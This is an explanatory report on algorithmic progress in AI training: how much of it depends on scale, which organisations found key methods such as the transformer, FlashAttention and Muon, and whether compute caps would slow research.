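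These figures are extrapolated from experiments that took three days on eight chips. By the formula 6 × N × D, the largest transformer needed about 2 × 10^17 operations, and 1.3 × 10^22 is 65,000 times more. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they fixed the curves at 10^16 operations, where they had data, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total either way, so the evidence that they dominate is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

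The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, the simpler update rule that AdamW replaced had long seemed much worse for transformers, until other researchers found settings that removed most of the difference. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably understates the transformer's advantage, since attention helps most when the relevant word is far back. At 2017 levels of compute, the curves imply a 77-fold advantage, compared with 60-fold in Ho and colleagues' work and 20- to 50-fold in Sanderson and colleagues', so the extrapolation looks reasonable at least that far.

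### Do newer methods also favour large runs?

Both big changes are now several years old, and every serious developer has adopted them. For mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of 2 at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two other studies. One found a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10^20. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

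Better data may instead favor developers with less compute. Forethought cites a study that found filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce and hurts when there is enough of it. If that holds generally, small developers benefit most from the data improvements that dominated Patel and Han's small training runs.

Small-scale training has also become much more efficient. Nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this 600-fold fall combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models and offers the split only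 as plausible. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, the same rate that Patel and Han's experiments imply.

A method that needs scale can also help a developer with relatively little compute. Josephson gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek's most important methods, including mixture of experts, work best at scale, but about a tenth of Meta's chip-hours was enough to benefit from them. A university group with a hundredth of DeepSeek's compute would have gained less.

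### What 809 released models show

Mertens and colleagues approached the question with statistics on models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each of the 809 models they took the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They then fitted a regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

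Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which allows for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 per cent. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 30 per cent to about 49. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures one company's lasting advantage, which they call "secret sauce", and the residual covers whatever is specific to a single model.

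Each term can be converted into an equivalent gain in compute. The period term for the last part of the data is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024. The developer terms give DeepSeek a 2.3-fold advantage over small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia an advantage of about 61-fold. These differences matter most for smaller models, and there is weak evidence that companies that focus on small models are more efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th.

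At the frontier, compute outweighed all of this. The best score in the data rose from 30.2 per cent, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantage 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarize as 80 to 90 per cent.

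Below the frontier, methods mattered far more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

This can be consistent with the finding that methods help large runs most, because the two studies measure different things. Mertens and colleagues measure how much of the difference in scores comes from methods. At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold in their data, which would outweigh even a large gain from methods. Their supplementary regressions point the same way as the MIT experiments. The same conversion gives a shared gain of about 50-fold for the 61 larger models from major developers and about 1.7-fold for the 61 smaller ones, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no gain. With so few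 models in each group, this is only suggestive.

Three weaknesses affect the estimate for the frontier:

- The starting point is too low. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, and it was much stronger than Llama 2 70B. From the 2 × 10^25 operations that Sastry and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 to the 4 × 10^27 that Mertens and colleagues assume for GPT-4.5, compute grew 200-fold and not 5,000-fold.
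- Compute figures for large closed models come from one website's estimates. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of scale falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, and compute still dominated.
- The regression uses one coefficient for models of every size. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times more compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, extra compute explains about 1.7 of the rise of 2.5, or roughly 70 per cent.

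Compute was probably the largest single cause of frontier progress in this period, though 80 to 90 per cent looks too high.

### Why Anthropic reports the opposite

These results seem to contradict Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 that most recent gains came from better methods. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar claim the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thinks that frontier progress tracks compute less closely than outsiders expect and that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic has the records to know how its own models improved, but it also has an interest in appearing efficient.

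The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and they left out ten reasoning models because they could not count the compute such models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues, whose study ends in 2023, cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

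In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the acceleration down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, while others credit AI coding agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, much of what Kaplan describes comes from one new method, and a similar jump need not follow every year.

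Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify as either method or scale, since it is a new way of training that takes compute of its own. Forethought expects the gains from it to depend on scale, because it can only reinforce what the model already gets right some of the time, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier. No published experiment has measured how the gains vary with compute.

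The answer also depends on how much each factor changed. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute grew 5,000-fold, or about 12 doublings, against 3 for the shared 7.5-fold gain. If a company's training runs instead grow threefold in a year while its methods improve sixfold, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models, compute contributes 1.6 doublings and methods 2.6. Anthropic's recent progress may resemble this second case, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were smaller than outsiders had assumed. That may not be true of its unreleased models, which the figures on training compute did not cover. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Kaplan's charts end with three such models, the latest of which scores well above the best public Claude.

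When gains depend on scale, there is more than one way to divide progress between method and scale. On the MIT group's fitted curves, a transformer trained with 10^16 operations matches an LSTM trained with roughly 15 times as many, and at 10^18 the factor is roughly 90. A developer that moves from an LSTM at 10^16 to a transformer at 10^18 therefore increases its effective compute about 9,000-fold, measured against the LSTM. Crediting the transformer with its advantage at 10^16 gives a factor of 15 to method and 600 to scale, so scale supplies about 70 per cent of the doublings in effective compute. Crediting it with its advantage at 10^18 gives 90 to method and 100 to scale, so scale supplies half.

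Byrnes argues that the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 results largely from this ambiguity. After the switch to transformers, every larger run increased the measured advantage over the old design, and the increase counted as an improvement in methods even if nobody had found a better one.

### Did growing compute select the methods?

Known methods may favour large runs partly because researchers looked for them while runs were growing. The compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year, so developers had good reason to keep methods that would work at the next scale and drop those that would not. A technique that saved a great deal at 10^20 operations and nothing at 10^24 would have disappeared from the standard recipes, so a study of those recipes would not include it. Researchers limited to a fixed amount of compute might look for, and find, methods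 that suit it.

Forethought describes a related possibility, that each increase in compute makes a new set of methods useful that had no effect, or too little to notice, at smaller scales. Using an earlier version of the MIT study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the transformer. This suggests that a freeze on compute would slow the discovery of better methods. However, Forethought notes that there may be more to find at today's scale than there was at earlier ones, in which case past progress at constant compute is a poor guide to what researchers would find now.

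Davidson doubts that scale-dependence distorts companies' own estimates by much, because he thinks they compare old and new methods every few months, before compute has grown much. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

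Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. His small correction is compatible with the MIT group's large one because the difference compounds. In his example, the measured gain is a third higher than the gain at constant compute, and an excess of that size each year would compound to about eighteenfold over a decade.

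## Who found the methods that frontier models use?

Companies published the two changes that account for most of the efficiency gained up to 2023. Google introduced the transformer, and DeepMind introduced the Chinchilla rule. Frontier models also use dozens of lesser-known methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 of them to the papers that introduced them. By his labels, 29 came from companies and 7 from universities. He also estimated how much compute each paper's experiments used, to test whether a limit on compute would have prevented the research.

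### How Barnett built the list

Barnett compiled a list of methods by working backwards from two open-weight models of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers had described their training in detail. Llama 3 builds on Llama 2 and LLaMA 1, and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so the list covers all five models. A method qualified if the developers had used it in pretraining, however few citations it had, or if they credited it with inspiring a change of their own. The list includes 24 methods from the Llama models and 17 from the DeepSeek models. Only five appear in both: the transformer, byte-pair encoding, rotary position embedding, the update rule AdamW, and ZeRO, which splits the data needed for training across many chips. The true overlap is probably larger, since developers don't cite every standard component.

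For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips for the 23 methods where he could establish it. Nine methods took a negligible number of operations. Eight of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could test them with a few training steps on a large cluster instead of training a whole model.

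This procedure can find only published methods. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how they train their strongest models, so the list may miss their best ideas. It also omits post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which has become much more important since 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar count since, so the best available evidence describes models about two years old.

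### Which methods came from universities

| Type of method | Total | From universities | University methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | 8 | 1 | RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale a network's internal numbers |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 | Byte-pair encoding; ending training on high-quality text |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 7 | 2 | FlashAttention; warp specialization, a way of dividing work within a chip |
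| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | |
| Splitting training across chips | 9 | 1 | Context parallelism, which divides long texts among chips |
| Training procedure | 6 | 1 | AdamW |

Universities contributed to most types of method, but companies supplied both scaling laws and nearly all the techniques for training on large clusters. The two sectors differ more clearly in how much compute their methods took than in the types of method they found. Nine methods took a measurable amount of compute but less than 10^21 operations, and five of those came from universities. Of the 18 that took more, universities supplied one, the finding about high-quality text.

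The university share has also fallen, from four of the ten methods dated before 2020 to three of the 26 since. Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, reports on a 2023 paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in a given year. The paper also found that about 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. If universities built about 4 per cent of the largest models, their 19 per cent share of Barnett's methods is much larger.

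A simple count also gives every method the same weight. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule saved far more compute than most of the others, and both came from companies. The university share would therefore be well below 19 per cent if methods were weighted by the compute they saved.

Barnett assigns 22 of the 36 methods to the United States alone, six to China and three to Britain. Two are joint American work with Britain or France, and Germany, Canada and Singapore have one each. Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite themselves. Five of the six Chinese methods are DeepSeek's own. Without them, China would have one of the remaining 31 methods, and the universities' share would rise to 23 per cent.

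Because only seven methods are credited to universities, a few doubtful labels matter. One is for LLM.int8(), a technique that stores a model's parameters as 8-bit numbers to save memory. Barnett assigns it to industry, but it was joint work. Its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington and wrote the paper with colleagues at Meta and Hugging Face. According to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), such cases are common in language research because staff move between universities and companies, and academics use infrastructure that companies built, such as Google's chips and cloud. Another doubtful label is for context parallelism, which Barnett calls academic. It has the second-highest hardware figure in the catalogue, equivalent to about 400 H100 chips, which is more than most university departments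 own.

Companies also dominate an earlier count. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, took innovations from a survey of language models and checked which ones the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted by June 2023. They left out GPT-4 and two others because too little was public. Of the 26 innovations with a company affiliation, 14 came from Google (not counting DeepMind), five from OpenAI and three from Meta. The ten models adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. The count excluded innovations with only academic authors, such as Adam, the update rule that AdamW modifies, so it cannot show the share that came from universities.

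Cottier and colleagues call their selection somewhat arbitrary, and the entries support that description. The transformer paper accounts for three of the 26, and Noam Shazeer, then at Google, wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine. The list credits Google with LayerNorm, although two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto. Only four methods appear on both this list and Barnett's: the transformer, rotary position embedding, the activation function SwiGLU and the Chinchilla rule. Companies lead on both lists, which makes the finding more credible because the selections are so different, but neither list gives a precise figure for the companies' share.

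### Byte-pair encoding

In 2015 a typical neural translation system had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle any others. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) solved this at the University of Edinburgh in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* by adapting a data-compression algorithm that Philip Gage had published in 1994. The procedure starts with every word spelled out in single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. If the training text consists mostly of "newest", "low", "widest" and "lower", it first joins "e" to "s" and then "es" to "t", making "est" a single token.

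Byte-pair encoding is a compromise between words and characters. The German half of the Edinburgh training text contained 100 million words, and the 1.75 million distinct words among them were far too many for a network's vocabulary. Splitting the text into characters reduced the vocabulary to 3,000 symbols but made the text 550 million symbols long. Byte-pair encoding produced 112 million tokens from a vocabulary of 63,000 and left no unknown words in the test text. Since training compute is 6 × N × D, training a model of the same size on the characters would take about five times as many operations as training it on these tokens.

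Each network trained for about a week. Barnett estimates that the whole paper took 9 × 10^18 operations, on hardware about 2 per cent as fast as one H100. He classes the work as academic, though the Edinburgh group did it with a Samsung research institute in Poland. Rico Sennrich, the first author, also co-wrote the RMSNorm paper, so he contributed to two of the seven university methods.

### The transformer

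*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. All eight authors did the work at Google, though Aidan Gomez gave the University of Toronto as his affiliation. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with attention, and Shazeer proposed the form of attention that the paper uses. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer processes all the tokens in a training passage at once, so the chips spend less time idle. The paper's English–German experiments used byte-pair encoding.

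The group trained its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, taking 12 hours for the smaller model and three and a half days for the larger. The smaller model beat the best earlier English–German system with 23 times fewer operations. Barnett puts the paper's total at 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight H100s running at 30 per cent of their top speed could perform that many in under five hours.

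Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues at the University of Montreal had already introduced attention for translation in 2014, and the Edinburgh group used the Montreal system for its experiments. Barnett acknowledges that he does not count the research on which a paper builds, so here his count leaves out an academic contribution to the most important method on the list.

### Rotary position embedding

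A transformer's attention scores do not depend on the order of the tokens unless its designers add information about that order. The Google group added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the numbers representing each token. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced this addition with a rotation. Its six authors all worked at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen.

To compute an attention score, a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers, a "query" from the current token and a "key" from another one. Rotary embedding groups the numbers into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It turns the query's arrow by an angle mθ, where m is the token's position in the text, and the key's arrow by nθ, where n is the other token's position. The contribution of one pair to the score is then:

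|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. The positions enter only through m − n, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the document. Earlier methods had also achieved this, but *rotary embeddings*, a blog post from the open research group EleutherAI, points out that some of them needed the full table of scores between all pairs of tokens. Many faster versions of attention never compute that table, and rotary embedding works with them too.

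The savings are modest. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, the Shenzhen group's model reduced its pretraining loss faster than BERT, an influential 2018 Google model, and translated better than the original transformer. After further training on six language tests, it was clearly better than BERT on three. A change of this kind also gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44 in the MIT experiments. Still, in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe the method as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

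Barnett estimates that the research took 9.6 × 10^19 operations on hardware about as fast as one H100. He dates the method to 3 February 2021, eleven weeks before the paper went online on 20 April, and gives no general rule for choosing dates. He may have chosen the earlier date because the idea first circulated in blog posts. *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a post translated from Chinese, derives the method and explains its name.

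### FlashAttention

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) came from four researchers at Stanford and one at the University at Buffalo, and it started from a hardware bottleneck. Their A100 chips had 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, plus a tiny on-chip memory for each processor that was about ten times faster. Standard attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory and then reads it back, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

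FlashAttention divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory. A chip normally needs all of a token's scores at once to turn them into weights that add up to one. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects the result as each block arrives. It also recalculates the scores when working out how to adjust the parameters, which is quicker than storing and fetching them.

In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the method recalculates some values. It trained GPT-2 three times faster than two standard programs did. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives a typical speedup of two to three times over a standard implementation. The research behind FlashAttention took about 6.2 × 10^20 operations,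 on hardware equal to two or three H100s.

Legal thresholds count operations, so adopting FlashAttention does not help a developer stay below one. It does reduce the chip-hours needed for the same run, which matters for rules about cluster size. Like FlashAttention, thirteen of Barnett's 36 methods give the same mathematical result as what they replaced, including all nine for splitting training across chips. Most of their benefit is in speed or memory. Barnett's list therefore covers a broader kind of progress than the efficiency estimates in the previous sections, most of which count only operations.

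### How much compute the research took

The research behind the four methods described above used very little hardware, but later research used more. For the 27 methods whose experimental operations could be measured, the number of operations per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The number of operations that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. The compute used to train notable models grew faster still, at about fourfold a year. By this measure, the compute needed to find a method has therefore fallen relative to the compute needed to train the models that use it.

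The amount of compute used to find a method is a poor guide to how much compute the method saves. The Chinchilla research took 1.05 × 10^23 operations, about 2,600 times as many as the transformer paper, but in the MIT group's reconstruction it saved far less compute than the transformer did. Finding a scaling law takes a lot of compute because researchers have to train many models of different sizes.

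Barnett's totals include only experiments that the papers report. According to the contributions note in the transformer paper, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and most of those are probably missing from the 4 × 10^19. Barnett describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. They are not a lower bound on what the discoveries required, because the researchers could have used less.

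Testing a method at full scale can also take more compute than discovering it. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10^22 operations in the 2022 paper that introduced it and 8.6 × 10^22 in DeepSeek's later validation. The experiments in a 2022 paper on training with 8-bit numbers took 5.5 × 10^21 operations, and those in a 2023 paper that applied the idea to large language models took about 20 times as many. Barnett lists these follow-ups as separate methods, so the catalogue contains fewer than 36 distinct ideas. For most of the other methods, he counted only the first paper.

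### Would a compute cap have prevented the research?

Barnett considered two kinds of compute cap, one on the operations an actor may use per period, such as 10^21 a month, and one on the speed of the hardware an actor may own. He counted how many methods could have been developed with experiments that stayed under each cap, at various levels. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about export controls, since rival states probably have enough chips for such research.

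GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations to train, and 21 of the 36 methods in the catalogue needed fewer than that. Counting unreported experiments would lower this number, but 15 methods would still fit under the cap if every group had used ten times as much compute as its paper reported. Barnett expects that under a strict limit researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon failures sooner, which would raise the number.

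The hardware result depends on how the 13 methods with no known hardware figure are counted. Of the other 23, 14 fit within the cap of eight H100s and nine exceed it. Nine of the 13 took more than 6.5 × 10^22 operations, which would occupy eight H100s for over ten months at 30 per cent of top speed. If those nine count as blocked and the remaining four as feasible, the cap would have allowed 18 of the 36 methods, so Barnett's "half" holds. Seven of the nine methods known to exceed the cap are techniques for splitting training across chips, which an actor limited to eight chips has little use for but an actor that secretly assembled a large cluster would need.

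The methods' dates matter more than either correction. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed 21 of the 28 methods from before 2024 and none of the eight from 2024, which took between 2.8 × 10^21 and 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Five of those eight are DeepSeek's, and a company about to build a method into its next model has good reason to test it at scale, so the experiments may have been larger than the discoveries required. Still, the cap would have allowed mostly older methods, so the result is weaker evidence about research today than about research in 2020.

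Barnett makes a similar point by extending the trends. By 2028, the median method would need 10^24 operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress, but they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A government that wanted to slow the search for better methods would therefore have to restrict clusters much smaller than the ones that train frontier models.

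## Who can find the next large gain?

If the compute used to develop new methods keeps growing as fast as it did in Barnett's catalogue, only companies with large research budgets will find the next big gain. Two events in 2026 make this less certain. In September, a startup called Magic matched the pretraining loss of a leading open-weight model with about one-fiftieth as many operations. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI systems probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

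### Where the large developers' compute goes

Experiment compute is what a developer uses for research runs rather than for the final training runs of the models it releases. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers whose combined compute spending in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, also spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

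Experiments take so much compute because a developer has to train models with and without a change to test it. The developer also has to do this at several sizes, since the gain may vary with scale. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla rule. Most changes fail, and testing them takes compute too.

Final training runs seem to have become a small part of Anthropic's compute spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the rental prices that made a GPT-4-sized run cost $100 million, 10^26 operations would cost $500 million, or about 5 per cent of that quarter's spending. This gives a rough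 ceiling on the share spent on final runs, but it doesn't show how much goes to experiments, because much of the rest is spent on serving customers.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a little about how it divides its research compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports from this disclosure that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development and AI-driven research used about 12 per cent. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs. The 12 per cent figure suggests that people still directed most of the research compute in July,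 even though AI already wrote most of the company's code.

Epoch AI thinks a large experiment budget probably does produce better methods, for three reasons. Large developers can test whether an idea works at scale, they benefit most from methods that need scale, and they can outbid others for researchers. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

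A developer with little compute may also find the next large gain. It has more reason to look for savings, and a risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes less money than one that fails in a large run. DeepSeek developed two widely admired methods under these conditions, one that compresses the records attention has to store and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Past gains are also weaker evidence for the value of large experiment budgets than they seem. Google's researchers tested the transformer on a single machine with eight chips, so Google's advantage in that case may have been its staff rather than its compute.

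### Muon and the training-speed contest

Muon, a method developed outside the large companies, replaces AdamW as the rule for updating many of a model's parameters. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators published it in a blog post in December 2024. It builds on Shampoo, an update rule that Google researchers introduced in 2018.

AdamW treats every parameter separately. It starts from the gradient, a number that indicates which way, and how strongly, to move the parameter to lower the loss. It keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. Parameters therefore move by similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small.

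Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once, because a transformer's hidden layers store their parameters in matrices. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the amounts of stretching are the matrix's singular values. At each training step, Muon does the following:

1. It adds the new gradient matrix, G, to 95 per cent of the total carried over from earlier steps: M = 0.95M + G.
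2. It shrinks M until no singular value exceeds 1.
3. It pushes all the singular values towards 1 by repeating a short calculation. The simplest version replaces M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM, which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.
4. It multiplies the result by the step size and subtracts it from the parameters.

Jordan's group used a longer formula in the third step, with coefficients tuned to raise very small values quickly. After five rounds, the singular values are between about 0.7 and 1.2, which is close enough to 1.

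The third step matters because a few directions usually dominate M. An ordinary update changes the matrix almost entirely along those directions. Muon gives all directions about the same weight, and Jordan's group suspected that the ones ordinary updates neglect are important for learning. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do fast, and adds less than 1 per cent to the operations in a typical training run. Muon does not suit the token embeddings or the output layer, so its users keep AdamW for those.

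The group developed Muon in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a small language model in the shortest time on eight H100 chips, stopping when its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. The contest started from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35 in October 2024. By early 2025 other entrants had brought it below three minutes, and it has fallen further since. Because the contest measures time, entrants gain from faster software as well as from methods that need fewer operations.

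The starting run took about 7 × 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the compute of a large training run today. Testing whether Muon worked at a useful scale required far more chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran that test and reported the results in February 2025. Its researchers on the project included Jianlin Su, first author of the paper on rotary position embedding. The team had to add weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large, and rescale the updates so that matrices of different shapes changed at similar rates. With these changes, Muon needed about half as many operations as AdamW to reach the same loss.

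Moonshot then used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 10^23 operations, and in July 2025 released Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24. In the larger run, attention scores tended to grow until training became unstable, so the team also had to limit them by shrinking the parameters that produce them. The Kimi K2 run was about 400,000 times the size of the contest run, and each large increase along the way had exposed a problem that the smaller runs did not have.

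### Magic's fifty-fold saving

Magic builds models for coding and for automating AI research. It has far fewer chips than the frontier developers and describes itself as probably the smallest team training trillion-parameter models. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a run of 1.58 × 10^23 operations with its latest recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.67 × 10^24 operations. Magic's run used about half as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and cost about $0.5 million. A later Magic model, trained with ten times more compute for about $4 million, predicted text better than any open-weight base model in the comparison.

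Magic measured loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. It tested the models on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems, after deleting close matches from its training data. It trained models with its own recipe at four sizes, fitted a curve, and calculated how much compute the recipe would need to reach each rival's loss. The table gives the resulting compute savings.

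| Test text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all fields | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers only | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers only | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro ranges from 21-fold to 127-fold. A better network design or update rule should help on most kinds of text, so differences this large suggest that much of the gain comes from the choice of training data. Magic deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about well-known people. A company building a coding model can save compute by not teaching it things that a general chatbot needs, and some of the fifty-fold saving probably comes from this.

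The comparison also covers only pretraining. To check that a lower loss leads to a more capable model, Magic gave its models a short period of reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition problems in mathematics. The larger model solved 72 per cent, close to Kimi K3 at 75 and ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 65. The smaller model, which matched DeepSeek's loss, solved 31 per cent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had presumably received orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, so the test does not show what the smaller model could do with the same amount. It does show that a fifty-fold saving in pretraining is not a fifty-fold saving on the finished model, because the developer also has to do the reinforcement learning.

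Magic is harder to compare with the frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their base models. Magic cites efficiency gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark. If these figures are comparable with Magic's own, Magic's recipe is about 9 to 18 times more efficient than Meta's on the three main tests. Kaplan's and McCandlish's remarks about Anthropic's small training runs suggest that it may have made similar progress in private.

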